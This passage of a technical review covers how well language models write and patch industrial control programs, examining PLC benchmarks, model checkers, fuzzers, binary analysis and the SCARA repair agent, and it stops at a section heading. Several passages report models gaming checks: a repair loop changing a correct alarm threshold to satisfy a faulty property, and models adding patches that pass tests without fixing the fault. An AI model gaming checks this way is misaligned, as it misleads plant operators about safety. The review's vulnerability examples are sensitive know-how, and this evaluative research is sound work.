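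With GPT-5.5, every SemaPLC program compiled inside its project, but the output score was only 65.4. The score excludes outputs whose names identify them as alarms or faults, which are among the most important for safety.

To measure each check's contribution, Tu and colleagues added the checks one at a time, using a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The output score rose from 23.1 with no checks to 30.3 with the requirements review, 43.7 after adding compilation and 54.1 after adding the runtime tests. The runtime tests raised the compilation rate by only 1.5 points but cut the share of results lost because a program did not build or run from 19.7% to 3.3%. Most of their benefit therefore came from getting more programs to run. The share of results that were wrong because a program ran but produced incorrect values rose from about 17% to 24%, partly because more programs produced outputs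 to compare. The runtime tests also increased the amount of text the model processed by about three-quarters.

SemaPLC is already used in KUKA's programming software. According to internal project reports, it cut development time by 45% on average, but Tu and colleagues give no figures on faults in the delivered programs.

### Defects in 43 of 117 benchmark tasks

The 117 separate tasks come from Agents4PLC. Each has a written description and a set of formal properties that the model checker uses to judge a program. PLC engineers audited the tasks in three rounds before they were used, and found defects in how programs were judged in 43 of the 117 (37%). A further review brought the total number of revised tasks to 53 (45%).

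Tu and colleagues list the kinds of defect they corrected. The examples below are invented to show the effect of each:

| Defect | Example | Effect on the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong constant | The description sets an alarm at 90 degrees, the property at 80 | Correct programs fail |
| Contradiction | One property requires a valve to be open, another requires it to be closed | No program can satisfy both |
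| Tautology | "The pump is on or off" | Every program passes |
| Unsupported threshold | A property sets a five-second limit that the description never mentions | Reasonable programs fail |
| Duplicate property | The same property appears twice | One mistake counts double |
| Underspecified requirement | The description doesn't say which of two commands has priority | A reasonable choice may fail |

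Some of these defects make a system look worse than it is, and others make it look better. Tu and colleagues report scores only for the corrected tasks, so it is unclear how much the defects affected earlier results.

A defective property can do more damage in a repair loop than in a final score. If the alarm property contains the wrong temperature, the checker rejects a correct program, and the model may change the alarm to 80 degrees to satisfy it. The tautology lets any mistake through. These defects occurred in small tasks that researchers had prepared for publication. An engineer writing properties for an old plant program, perhaps without complete documentation, could easily make similar mistakes.

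The scoring also limits what a pass means, because a program passes if it satisfies at least 80% of its properties. The corrected benchmark has 607 properties, or about five per task, so a typical program can pass while violating one, possibly the one that keeps two valves from opening together.

Second, the model checker often can't decide whether a program satisfies a property. In a separate analysis of 1,293 SemaPLC programs, 32 used a common type of timer, and the checker failed to decide any of their 174 properties. Tu and colleagues count undecided properties as failures, so some correct programs receive low scores. A plant that relied on this checker would have no formal evidence about those timers.

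### Comparing programs after every scan

A control program can also give a wrong output briefly and then recover. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 301 tasks built to catch such errors. Each task has a reference program, and two PLC engineers reviewed the requirements against it. The test software runs the model's program and the reference with the same inputs, starting values and simulated clock. It compares every output after every scan cycle, and a single mismatch means failure. This is a stricter measure than the share of matching scans, which Chang and Khan reported for recovered programs.

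One example is a shift register, which stores four bits and moves each one along by a position when a signal arrives. GPT-4o wrote the assignments in the wrong order:

```
(* correct: save the old values first *)
Q3 := Q2;  Q2 := Q1;  Q1 := Q0;  Q0 := D0;

(* GPT-4o: the new value spreads to all four bits *)
Q0 := D0;  Q1 := Q0;  Q2 := Q1;  Q3 := Q2;
```

Structured Text executes these assignments one after another, so in the second version Q1 receives the new Q0 instead of the old one. The outputs in the test were:

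| Scan | Action | Correct output | GPT-4o's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | set all bits to 1 | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | shift in a 0 | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | hold | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | reset | 0000 | 0000 |

The program compiles and ends with the right output, so it would pass a test that checked only the last scan. If the bits controlled four valves, three of them would have been in the wrong position for two scans.

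Chen and colleagues tested eight models, alone and with versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and AutoPLC. Of the 9,632 resulting programs, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% behaved correctly, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled behaved incorrectly.

They examined 157 faulty programs that five of the models had written without any repair loop:

| Main error | Programs |
|---|---|
| Outputs updated wrongly | 43 |
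| Arithmetic or limits | 35 |
| Timing or order of calls | 25 |
| Reset or priority | 15 |
| Stored values lost or overwritten | 14 |
| Detecting when a signal changes | 13 |
| Starting values | 9 |
| Numerical precision | 3 |

In one timing error, a program ran a timer before passing it the current reading from a motion sensor. The timer used the previous scan's reading, so the light came on one scan late. A second reviewer independently classified 40 of the failures and agreed with the first on 33, so the counts in each category are reasonable estimates, not exact figures.

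Most of these errors were temporary. In 144 of the 157 programs, the outputs matched the reference again after a mismatch. Checking only the last scan would have missed 98 failures (62%), and checking every fifth scan plus the first and last would have missed 34 (22%).

A match in every scan is evidence only about the tested inputs, and the typical task has one input sequence of 15 scans. The comparison also leaves out the machine being controlled. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects generated programs to a simulated plant and records safety violations separately from task completion.

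### What compiler feedback and self-written tests add

The same experiment shows how little a higher compilation rate can mean. The figures are averages over the eight models:

| Method | Compiled | Behaved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 84.9% | 74.6% |
| LLM4PLC version | 90.5% | 74.4% |
| Agents4PLC version | 88.2% | 76.3% |
| AutoPLC version | 72.3% | 62.9% |
| CycleGen | 94.9% | 83.3% |

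With the LLM4PLC version, the share of programs that compiled rose by almost six percentage points, but the share that behaved correctly did not rise. These results do not measure the original systems, because Chen and colleagues left out the formal verification in LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC for lack of suitable properties to check, and connected AutoPLC to a different compiler.

Their own method, CycleGen, has the model write a set of tests and then, in a separate conversation, five programs. It gives each program that fails to compile one repair attempt, then selects the program that does best on the tests. Most of the improvement came from having five programs to choose from. Compiler repair added 2.3 points and the tests added 1.6.

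Model-written tests are often wrong. In a smaller trial, Chen and colleagues ran 138 of these test sets on the correct reference programs, and 63 sets rejected the reference in at least one case. CycleGen uses the tests only to choose among programs, but in a repair loop a wrong test would prompt the model to change a correct program.

Chen and colleagues also ran SemaPLC's published code with GPT-4o. One repair per check raised the share of correct programs from 32% to 46%. A second repair brought no gain, because it fixed three programs and broke three others. SemaPLC accepted 75 programs as finished, and 69 of them were correct, so its acceptance was fairly reliable in this trial. It never accepted another 69 correct programs. The low overall success rate is weaker evidence about SemaPLC, because GPT-4o is an old model and the trial limited the number of calls and the running time.

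### A security patch that compiles

The most common error in Chen and colleagues' list, a wrongly updated output, is also easy to introduce with a security patch. Suppose that an operator's screen sends a number that selects one of ten pump speeds. The original program does not check the number, and a model proposes this patch:

```
(* speeds : ARRAY[1..10] OF INT *)
IF index > 10 THEN
    RETURN;                      (* the patch *)
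END_IF;
speed := speeds[index];
pump  := run AND NOT stop;
```

The patched program compiles. It also passes a replay of the known attack if that attack used index 11, because the program returns before it reads the array. But the patch is superficial, because an index of 0 still reads outside the array. Also, while the index is above 10, the program never reaches the line that controls the pump. The output keeps its value from the previous scan, so a running pump keeps running after someone presses stop.

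A scan-by-scan comparison with the original program can reveal the pump fault, but only if the test presses stop while the index is invalid. Checking only the last scan will miss the fault if the index has become valid again by then. The comparison may not reveal the problem with index 0, because both versions read the same wrong location. A model checker could find that problem and return 0 as a counterexample if it were given the property that the index is between 1 and 10 whenever the program reads the array.

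The model could fix both faults by checking both limits and skipping only the array access. An engineer would still have to decide how fast the pump should run when the index is invalid.

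## Checking control programs with solvers, recovered state machines and fuzzing

Tests cover a limited number of scans, but a control program may run for months. A model checker can cover every possible sequence of inputs if a tool first turns the program into formulas. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) presents an open-source tool that does this for Structured Text and ladder diagrams. It builds on ESBMC, a model checker that passes its formulas to an SMT solver.

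### One scan cycle as a formula

For Structured Text, ESBMC-PLC+ uses the MATIEC compiler to translate the program into C. It then places the program in an endless loop in which each pass represents one scan cycle:

1. Every input receives a new unknown value, so the analysis covers any reading at any time.
2. The program runs once. Outputs, timers and counters keep their values for the next pass.
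3. An assertion checks the safety property.

The checker represents each scan as a transition, a formula that relates the stored values before the scan and the current inputs to the stored values afterwards. A timer is one more stored number. For an on-delay timer, which switches its output on after its input has been on for a set time, the number rises by one in each scan while the input is on and returns to zero when the input goes off. The output is on once the number reaches the preset value. ESBMC-PLC+ measures time in scans, so with its default scan time of 10 milliseconds, a two-second delay becomes 200 scans.

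The engineer lists the safety properties in a short text file. A property might require that two outputs are never on together, or that a response follows a trigger within a certain number of scans.

### Bounded model checking and k-induction

Suppose that two motors turn the same shaft in opposite directions and must never run together. In this invented program, each motor has a start button and keeps running once started. Both are off at the beginning, and the stop button is left out for simplicity:

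```
A := A OR startA;
B := B OR (startB AND NOT A);
```

The second line refuses to start motor B while A is running, but the first line has no such check for B.

Bounded model checking searches for a violation within a fixed number of scans, k. With k = 1, the solver receives one copy of the transition, the starting values and the condition that A and B are both on afterwards. There is no solution, because B can start in the first scan only if A is off. With k = 2, the solver receives two linked copies and finds a counterexample:

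| Scan | startA | startB | A afterwards | B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | on | off | on |
| 2 | on | off | on | on |

The obvious repair is to add the missing check to the first line:

```
A := A OR (startA AND NOT B);
B := B OR (startB AND NOT A);
```

Bounded model checking now finds no violation in two scans or in a thousand, but one could still occur in scan 1,001. A method called k-induction can rule this out with two checks. The base case is a bounded check of the first k scans. For the inductive step, the solver assumes that the property held for k scans in a row, starting from any stored values, and looks for a violation in the next scan. If neither check finds one, the property holds in every scan.

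Here k = 1 is enough. The base case holds because both motors start off and the first scan can start only one of them. For the inductive step, suppose that at most one motor is on after one scan and both are on after the next. Motor B must already have been on, since the second line can start it only when A is off. But the first line can't start A while B is on, so A must already have been on as well. This contradicts the assumption, so the solver finds no solution.

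The inductive step can fail even when the program is correct, because the solver may start from values that the program can never reach, such as a negative timer reading. A larger k sometimes excludes these cases. If it doesn't, ESBMC returns "unknown".

### Results, and a proof about the wrong program

Dantas and colleagues ran ESBMC-PLC+ on 18 small programs, such as controllers for tanks, elevators and traffic lights. It reached the expected verdict on each, finding 11 safe and 7 with a violation. They also compared its speed with that of nuXmv, the model checker in LLM4PLC. These are the times for the safe version of each program:

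| Program | Stored timer values | ESBMC-PLC+ | nuXmv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 0 | 0.05 s | 0.04 s |
| Bottle filling | 2 | 0.04 s | 86 s |
| Elevator | 2 | 0.19 s | 86 s |
| Traffic light | 8 | 0.19 s | no result after 120 s |

The nuXmv method in this table builds a description of all reachable states, and each timer can multiply the number of states by 32,768. ESBMC-PLC+ represents each timer as a row of unknown bits for the solver. This difference matters for repairs because the model checker that Tu and colleagues used to judge SemaPLC's programs also failed on timers. But the comparison covers only four programs, and its result depends partly on a translator that Dantas and colleagues wrote to convert them for nuXmv.

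Any such translation risks leaving out behavior that the check depends on, as one of the 18 programs shows. An earlier version of the tool ignored timers in graphical ladder diagrams. In its model of a traffic-light program, the orange light never came on and the other lights never changed, so nothing could go wrong and the tool reported the program as safe. The new version included the timer and proved three properties of the full program in 37 milliseconds.

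Dantas and colleagues have not proved that their formulas for timers and counters match the IEC standard. *K-ESBMC* (2026) addresses this problem with an executable formal definition of the ladder language, so that researchers can check a verifier's translation against it.

### When 32,767 + 1 is −32,768

A correct translation can still differ from the controller in how it handles numbers. A signed 16-bit integer ranges from −32,768 to 32,767, and adding 1 to the largest value usually gives the smallest. PLC verifiers generally treat integers as unbounded or 32 bits wide. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) examines this mismatch for cheap controllers based on Arduino boards, many of which use 16-bit arithmetic.

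One example is a tank alarm that should sound at 80% full. The program takes a sensor reading between 0 and 1,023 from an analog-to-digital converter and multiplies it by 100 as a step in calculating the percentage. With 32-bit integers, ESBMC proves that the alarm always sounds when it should. With 16-bit integers, it finds a counterexample at a reading of 898, or about 88%. The product should be 89,800 but wraps around to 24,264, which the program converts to 23%, so the alarm does not sound. With 16-bit integers the alarm can never sound, because the largest possible product corresponds to only 32%. The engineer can fix the program by using a wider integer type for the calculation.

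An obvious precaution is to check every program for 16-bit overflow. Dantas and colleagues tried this on 123 programs from two public collections, first with unrestricted inputs and then with each integer input limited to the range of the board's converter:

| Inputs | Safe | Unknown | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 16-bit value | 32 | 37 | 54 |
| 0 to 1,023 | 32 | 91 | 0 |

All 54 "unsafe" results were false alarms. In a typical case, the program subtracts 5 from an input. The solver sets that input to −32,764, which makes the result too small for 16 bits, but the converter can't supply a negative number. The same 54 programs also failed a 32-bit check, so the 16-bit integers were not the cause.

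ESBMC-Arduino avoids these false alarms automatically. It uses each input's address in the program to tell whether the input is analog, and it gets the converter's range from a short description of the board. But it moved the 54 programs from "unsafe" to "unknown", so the number it proved free of overflow stayed at 32, about a quarter. A second model checker, CBMC, found no overflow in the 54 given the same input limits, but its check was bounded.

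Real cases of the tank-alarm mistake seem to be rare. None of the 123 programs contained one. Dantas and colleagues found no multiplication by a constant of three or more digits in a further 341 Structured Text programs. Most of this public code handles on/off signals and timers, so programs that process many analog readings may be more at risk.

The input limits can make a security check miss an attack. Dantas and colleagues assume that there is no attacker and treat every integer input as a sensor reading. But if a number arrives over the network, like the pump-speed selection in the previous section's example, an attacker may be able to send −32,764. A limit of 0 to 1,023 would exclude that value from the analysis, so the tool could approve a vulnerable program.

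### Ta'veren recovers a state machine from the binary

A sensor reading can also be wrong even though the hardware can produce it. *Discovering Blind-Trust Vulnerabilities in PLC Binaries via State Machine Recovery* (Dong, Raj and colleagues, 2026) defines a blind-trust vulnerability as a missing or incomplete check on input from sensors and other attached devices, which leads to unsafe behavior. The programmer assumed that certain readings would never occur, such as an out-of-range value or contradictory values from two sensors. Such readings can come from a broken sensor or from one that an attacker has tampered with.

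Their example is a water tank with a low-level sensor and a high-level sensor. The program starts the pump when the low sensor reports a low level and stops it when the high sensor reports that the tank is full. If the low sensor then wrongly reports a low level, the program restarts the pump without checking the high sensor, and the tank can overflow. The repair starts the pump only if the high sensor is off.

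Dong and colleagues built Ta'veren to find such faults without source code. Many control programs are state machines, which move between a few stages, such as "filling" and "pump stopped". Ta'veren recovers these stages from the binary in four steps:

1. It finds the function that runs once per scan, by looking for a function with many branches that the program calls in a loop.
2. It identifies the variables that record the current stage. They keep their values between scans, influence which branch the program takes, and are read before the program overwrites them.
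3. Starting from each known stage, it runs the scan function symbolically, and an SMT solver supplies inputs that lead to a new stage.
4. It merges all program states that have the same stage and the same outputs.

The merging keeps the analysis manageable. For one traffic-light program, ordinary symbolic execution with a path limit of 100,000 produced 99,470 states, while Ta'veren needed 14.

The user can then check safety policies against the recovered state machine. A policy may forbid two outputs from being on together, forbid a certain transition, or limit how long a stage lasts. Recovery took minutes for most binaries and about ten hours for two car-wash controllers, but checking the policies took less than half a second. The user can therefore add or correct a policy without repeating the recovery. After a patch, Ta'veren would have to recover the state machine again, but the policies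 could stay the same. VeriBin, by comparison, judges a patched binary by its differences from the old one.

Dong and colleagues tested 22 binaries with 20 policies and found 23 violations, 17 of them caused by blind trust. One of those 17 was in a warehouse lift that stops only when the current rack number equals the assigned one. If the sensor reports a higher number, the lift keeps going up. Most of the other six were programming mistakes, such as turning on the red pedestrian light instead of the green one. The researchers confirmed the violations by running the source code with the inputs Ta'veren generated.

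The binaries came from example projects and from programs written for the study, so the results don't show how common such faults are in real plants. Ta'veren doesn't support the proprietary formats of Siemens and Rockwell controllers. The user must also tell it where the program stores its inputs and outputs, and a missing input can hide whole stages. It doesn't cover memory errors, the kind of fault that ICSPatch repairs.

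### Fuzzing a program that remembers earlier scans

ICSQuartz, by Villa and colleagues, fuzzes Structured Text source code to look for memory errors. It compiles the code with RuSTy, an open-source compiler, and adds checks for any access outside an array.

The harness has to keep the program's stored values between scans to catch errors that build up over several of them. But if it never resets those values, new inputs may eventually stop having any effect. ICSQuartz compares the stored values before and after each scan and resets the program when they haven't changed. It also sometimes returns part of the input to its initial value, because many control programs wait for a particular signal before starting a new round.

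To test these strategies, Villa and colleagues wrote 12 programs with memory errors that depend on earlier scans. They ran each fuzzer ten times on each program:

| Fuzzer | Runs that found the error (of 120) | Programs with at least one success (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| ICSQuartz | 113 | 12 |
| ICSQuartz without these strategies | 1 | 1 |
| FieldFuzz, for PLCs | 9 | 1 |
| AFL++, for ordinary software | 6 | 4 |
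| ICSFuzz, for PLCs | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows that keeping the stored values is not enough. The version tested there also ran several consecutive scans, but it reset the program after a fixed number. In ten of the 12 programs, 99.9% of its scans changed nothing.

For every crash, ICSQuartz saves the full sequence of inputs since the last reset, so a tester can replay it on a patched program. The program can pass this test and still have the bug. If the patch changes a stored value in an early scan, the replay may no longer reach the state in which the program used to crash, although a slightly different sequence still could.

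Villa and colleagues also fuzzed 63 programs built from OSCAT, an open-source library that several PLC vendors distribute. About 25 crashed within an hour. One crash revealed a vulnerability in a function that turns a month number into a name in a chosen language. The function checked whether the language number was too high but not whether it was negative, so it could read memory outside its table. The pump-speed patch has the same one-sided check. Villa and colleagues reproduced the fault on a real PLC, and a fix followed in October 2024.

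RuSTy caused other crashes by compiling certain loops incorrectly. Those faults do not occur with other PLC compilers. A harness built with a different compiler from the plant's can therefore report errors that the plant's controller doesn't have, and may also miss real ones.

### Who writes the properties

Checks for overflow and memory errors work on any program without a description of its purpose. A tool can't work out from the code that two motors must never run together, or whether an input comes from a sensor or the network. People have to supply this information:

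| Tool | Starts from | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| ESBMC-PLC+ | Source code | Safety properties |
| ESBMC-Arduino | Source code | A description of the board; safety properties for anything beyond overflow |
| Ta'veren | Binary | Locations of inputs and outputs; safety policies |
| ICSQuartz | Source code | Adjustments to the harness |

The Personnel Access System at GSI, a particle accelerator center in Germany, keeps people out of areas exposed to particle beams. Its control program has too many possible configurations for GSI to test them all. GSI asked the physics laboratory CERN to verify the program (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025, *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*). CERN used PLCverif, a model-checking tool that it had developed for its own controllers and released as open-source software in 2020 (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022, *PLCverif*).

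GSI's engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program, and another CERN team verified it. The requirements were tables, state machines and logic diagrams that the verification team could translate into formulas. When the program did not match the requirements, the teams looked for the cause, corrected one or the other and repeated the check.

The program also used Siemens functions whose code the manufacturer keeps hidden. PLCverif can't analyze a function without its code, so the verification team had to write substitutes. One of the hidden functions raises an error if a device doesn't confirm a command in time. The team ran it in Siemens' simulator, recorded its inputs and outputs cycle by cycle, and wrote their own version. They then used PLCverif to check that their version gave the same outputs in every recorded scenario. This function alone required six tables of 25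 cycles each and about 100 lines of code. The substitute may still differ from the original in situations the team didn't simulate.

By the end, the program fully matched the formal requirements. Across CERN's verification projects, though, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that the most common cause of a mismatch between program and requirements was an incomplete requirement, not a fault in the program. For example, one requirement may be that an output turns on when a first signal arrives, and another that it turns off when a second signal arrives, but neither covers the case where both arrive together. In other cases, the engineers knew that an input could take only certain values but had not written this down, so the checker returned counterexamples that could never happen. The 54 false alarms in the 16-bit overflow check also occurred because the inputs had no stated limits.

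An example in the ESBMC-PLC+ paper contains a more serious mistake. The program runs motor A for a set time, then switches A off and B on. One property requires that the two motors never run together, and the other that B never run while A is off. Together, they forbid B from running at all. ESBMC-PLC+ correctly reported that the program violates the second property, and Dantas and colleagues call this a real safety defect. Yet the program does what its description asks. The fix they suggest would still switch A off when B starts, so it would violate the same property. A language model required to satisfy both properties could succeed only by writing a program in which B never starts. Tu and colleagues also found such contradictions in their benchmark audit.

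None of the papers on ESBMC-PLC+, ESBMC-Arduino, Ta'veren or ICSQuartz reports a test on a security patch written by a language model. ICSQuartz uses a language model only to draft part of the harness. The GSI project did not involve model-written code either. Its separation of teams follows the industrial safety standard IEC 61511, which recommends that an independent body validate critical software. A plant that let one language model write both a patch and the properties for checking it would lose that independence. Many plants would find it hard to set up an independent team, since formal verification requires specialists. In *Working Together for Safer Systems*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues give this need for specialists as one of the main reasons formal verification is not yet common practice in the process industry.

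## SCARA: an agent that repairs industrial software without source code

ICSPatch needs an input that crashes the controller, and RLPatch needs a fix from the vendor. A plant owner may have only a list of possible flaws that a scanning tool has found in a binary. *SCARA* (Ning, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that starts from such a list. The agent discards the flaws that nobody could trigger under the plant's operating conditions, chooses a remedy for each of the others and checks the result.

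Ning and colleagues believe SCARA is the first system to cover all these steps for industrial software without source code. In 2023, ICSPatch could already produce a working patch from a crash, but only for compiled control logic. SCARA also covers device firmware and protocol handlers (programs that interpret network messages), and it can start from a flaw that is only suspected.

The paper's abstract outlines the method and the main results. It does not name a language model, explain which decisions one makes, or give details of individual cases.

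### Where the suspected flaws come from

SCARA takes its candidates from an earlier binary analysis. Eleven days before the SCARA paper, Ning, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the Dark Matter*, described a detector that could supply them. It repairs nothing, but it builds a "software supply chain knowledge graph", and SCARA uses a graph with the same abbreviation, SSCKG, to constrain its patches. The detector works in four steps:

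1. It converts the stripped binary into a graph of instructions, possible execution routes and data flows. For the firmware in the study, this graph had 847,000 nodes on average.
2. A language model labels what each piece of code does, using a fixed list. One label is `Coil_Write`, for code that switches an output on or off. A more specific one is `Unauthenticated_Coil_Write`, for code that does so without checking who sent the command.
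3. The detector merges the nodes into about 3,400 larger units and records how they are related, for example that one calls another or passes it untrusted data.
4. A second neural network estimates the risk of each unit.

Language models sometimes invent data flows. Ning and colleagues used a large model, DeepSeek-v3, to label decompiled functions and describe how data moves through them. To keep invented flows out of the training data, they used a separate tool to look up each claimed flow in the graph. The tool rejected 2,814 of 17,814 answers (15.8%), and the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-7B, on the rest. The smaller model can run on one graphics card without an internet connection, which suits plants with isolated networks. However, the tool checks only the data flows, so a wrong label can still get through if the flows are real.

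Two experts labeled 500 functions for comparison. The smaller model's labels were adequate for 94.2% of all the functions and 83.6% of the cryptographic ones. Of the 29 inadequate labels, 14 were too general, such as `Coil_Write` for a function that switches an output without authentication. That label omits the lack of authentication, which is the vulnerability, so it would not indicate to a patching tool that an authentication check is needed.

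On 50 firmware images, the detector raised an average of 12 false alarms per image, compared with 145 for the commercial scanner Black Duck and 82 for GPT-4. Many of the alarms it avoided concerned library code that the firmware never runs. Preparing and testing patches for 12 false alarms per image is still a lot of work, so it makes sense to filter the candidates before attempting repairs.

Some suspected flaws are hard to confirm or rule out from the binary alone. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that wrongly reported a Bluetooth encryption flaw because a firmware image contained constant and blank keys. The agent also asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, a device that records radio traffic, so they could check suspected communication flaws. SCARA is meant for software that may have no hardware interface, so such a test might not be possible.

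### Filtering by the plant's operating state

SCARA filters the candidates with a model of the industrial system's state that has nine components. The abstract doesn't list them, but an invented example shows why the operating state matters. Suppose that a controller accepts a configuration command only in maintenance mode, and that the command copies n bytes into a 64-byte buffer without checking n. A scanner that looks only at the copy will report an overflow. To trigger it, an attacker needs to satisfy two conditions:

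> n > 64 and mode = maintenance

If the plant always disconnects the controller from the network before switching it to maintenance mode, a remote attacker can't reach it in that mode. The candidate is infeasible for that attacker, although the program still has the defect. If a technician leaves the network cable connected during maintenance, the attack becomes possible. The owner would therefore need to repeat the analysis whenever operating procedures change.

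An SMT solver could make this decision by combining the two conditions with a formula for the plant's state. The SCARA abstract mentions neither symbolic execution nor SMT solving. In the detector paper, Ning and colleagues propose, as their next step, to pass high-risk paths to KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, or Z3, an SMT solver, to determine whether an attacker can reach them. SCARA's filter may be the result of that plan, but other methods can also rule out a candidate.

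A state model can also be wrong about the software. *AFL-ICP* (2026), a paper on fuzzing industrial protocols, lists three defects in a library for IEC 104, a protocol used to control power grids remotely. The library doesn't support some basic monitoring messages, it accepts data messages before receiving the command that should start data transfer, and it fails to check a message's length before processing it, which leads to out-of-bounds memory access. In a state model based on the protocol standard, data messages would have no effect before the start command, so an analysis using that model could rule out an attack that works on the actual library.

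### A filter, a hardened binary or a patch

For each remaining candidate, SCARA selects the strongest remedy available. The abstract names three types but doesn't define them or explain how SCARA ranks them. In their usual meanings, they differ in what happens to the defect:

| Remedy | Typical example | Effect on the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol mitigation | A firewall drops messages with an invalid length | The defect stays in the device |
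| Binary hardening | The compiled program gets a check for stack corruption | The defect often stays but is harder to exploit |
| Source patch | The faulty function gets the missing length check | A correct patch removes the defect |

A protocol filter can protect a device by blocking harmful messages before they arrive. For example, a firewall that blocked every message with an invalid length would prevent an attacker on the other side from triggering the memory error in the IEC 104 library. But the library would still not check the length, so the same message could trigger the error if it came from a laptop connected directly to the device, or if someone replaced the firewall and forgot to add the rule.

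The filter also has to interpret messages the same way the device does. *AFL-ICP* reports that libmodbus, a library for the Modbus protocol, uses the command type, not the message's length field, to determine where a message ends. A filter that uses the length field may therefore check different data from what the device processes.

Despite these weaknesses, a filter may be the best choice until the plant's next planned outage. The owner can often install it without changing the program or stopping the controller, and can easily remove it if it blocks legitimate commands.

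Hardening changes the program but may only limit the damage. A stack canary, for example, usually ends the program when it detects an overflow. This can prevent an attacker from taking control, but on a PLC it may also stop the industrial process.

It is less clear what a source patch means when the source code is missing. SCARA might edit reconstructed code, as SCRIBE's users do, or prepare a correction for the vendor. In the first case, it would also need a way to put the edited code back into the binary. SCARA presumably uses the knowledge graph to keep the patch consistent with the original program's functions and data flows. If so, a wrong label in the graph could lead it to reject a good patch or accept a bad one.

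### What makes the validation conditional

SCARA checks a remedy in two ways. "Behavioral-coverage preservation" appears to mean that the repaired program must still do what it did before, across the behaviors the check covers. "Independent replay" runs the attack input again, presumably in a part of the system that did not produce the remedy. If a remedy fails, "typed rejection feedback" gives a category of reason, which SCARA uses to guide the next attempt.

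Telling a model the category of failure could help it considerably. In SCRIBE's trial, the models abandoned correct patches after seeing only that a test had failed. Separate categories for "the attack still works" and "a normal function no longer works" would point the model to different corrections.

Ning and colleagues call the resulting evidence of correctness conditional, meaning it holds only under certain assumptions. The abstract doesn't list them, but several seem to follow from the method. The state model has to match the plant, and the replay has to reproduce how the real device would react. The behaviors SCARA compares also have to include those the plant needs, such as responding to the stop button in the pump-speed example.

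When the remedy is a protocol filter, the replay result depends on where the test sends the message. If the route includes the filter, the filter blocks the message and the remedy passes the test. If the test sends the message straight to the device, the original failure recurs. Both results are correct, but the first shows only that the filter protects that route.

### Fifteen cases

Ning and colleagues tested SCARA on OIS-RemedBench, a benchmark of 15 cases from firmware, protocol handlers and industrial control software. The abstract reports the results as percentages. The case counts below follow from the size of the benchmark, and the last column shows the range of true rates that would be compatible with each result at 95% confidence:

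| Reported result | Number of cases | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 20.0% of cases refuted as infeasible | 3 of 15 | 4% to 48% |
| 88.9% remediation success after reruns | 8 of 9, if each case counts once | 52% to 99.7% |
| 100% precision | not stated, at most 12 | 74% to 100% if it was 12 of 12 |

With only 15 cases, the results are consistent with a system that fixes anywhere from about half of vulnerabilities to almost all of them. Even this wide range assumes that the cases are a random sample of industrial vulnerabilities, which is rarely true of a benchmark that researchers assemble for their own system.

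A precision of 100% means that every candidate SCARA confirmed was a real vulnerability, but it doesn't show how many real ones SCARA missed. A filter that confirmed one obvious flaw and dismissed everything else would also have perfect precision. A wrongly dismissed flaw is usually worse for a plant owner than a false alarm, because the flaw won't be repaired.

The 88.9% success rate seems to leave out three of the 12 cases that remained after SCARA refuted three others. With 15 or fewer cases, only 8 of 9 gives 88.9%. SCARA may have been unable to decide whether the three omitted cases were feasible, or no suitable remedy may have been available. If all three were real vulnerabilities and counted as failures, the success rate would be 8 of 12, or 67%.

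### What reruns do to the success rate

The 88.9% success rate is from after "targeted reruns", which suggests that Ning and colleagues ran selected cases again. The abstract doesn't give the rate before the reruns, which could be much lower. For example, a system with a 50% chance of repairing a case on each independent attempt has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

Repeated attempts are reasonable if a reliable check decides when to stop, since a plant owner could also run the system several times. But each attempt gives a faulty remedy another chance to pass an imperfect check. For example, a check that wrongly accepts one faulty remedy in 20 has about a 23% chance of accepting at least one out of five. The reruns would also be weaker evidence if the researchers adjusted SCARA after seeing which cases had failed, because the adjustments might not help with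 new cases.

A remediation may also count as a success without removing the root cause, because SCARA can choose a protocol filter, which leaves the defect in the device. The abstract doesn't show how many of the successes were filters, hardened binaries or patches. Even a patch may leave the defect in place. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found models adding checks that satisfied the tests without fixing the underlying fault.

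### No reported trial on physical equipment

The SCARA abstract mentions no test on a physical controller. The group has a testbed, which it used for the detector, with hardware from five manufacturers, including Siemens, Schneider and Rockwell, and virtual control-room software. In that study, the detector fully identified 14 of 15 known vulnerabilities and partly identified the other. Four of the 15 affect products from Mitsubishi, ABB and Honeywell, none of which appear in the paper's list of testbed equipment, so it is unclear how the researchers tested these. The detector finds flaws by analyzing firmware files, which doesn't show that a repair will work on the device.

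Tests of ICSPatch and RLPatch on real PLCs measured how much each patch lengthened the scan cycle. A plant owner would need the same measurements for a binary that SCARA had hardened or patched, as well as the delay a protocol filter adds to commands that must arrive on time.

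## Kumushi and related studies: patches that pass the checks and still fail

SCARA's success rate doesn't show how many of its remedies removed the root cause. The largest studies that distinguish language models' root-cause patches from superficial ones use programs with public source code. In the most detailed of these studies, experts judged 57 of 305 patches (19%) superficial, although all 305 had stopped the known attack, passed the program's tests and survived 12 hours of fuzzing.

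### What carries over to binaries

Replay has the same weakness whether an engineer edits source code or a binary. Models probably also make the same mistakes in binary patches as in source patches, since a model that uses SCRIBE still writes its patch in C.

The tools for exposing a bad patch are harder to transfer to binaries. Most of the C and C++ studies rely on AddressSanitizer, which reports where an invalid memory access occurred. It is a compiler option, so it needs the source code. The researchers could also run the developers' tests and read code with meaningful names, which the owner of an abandoned binary often can't do.

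### Replay plus tests as the usual standard

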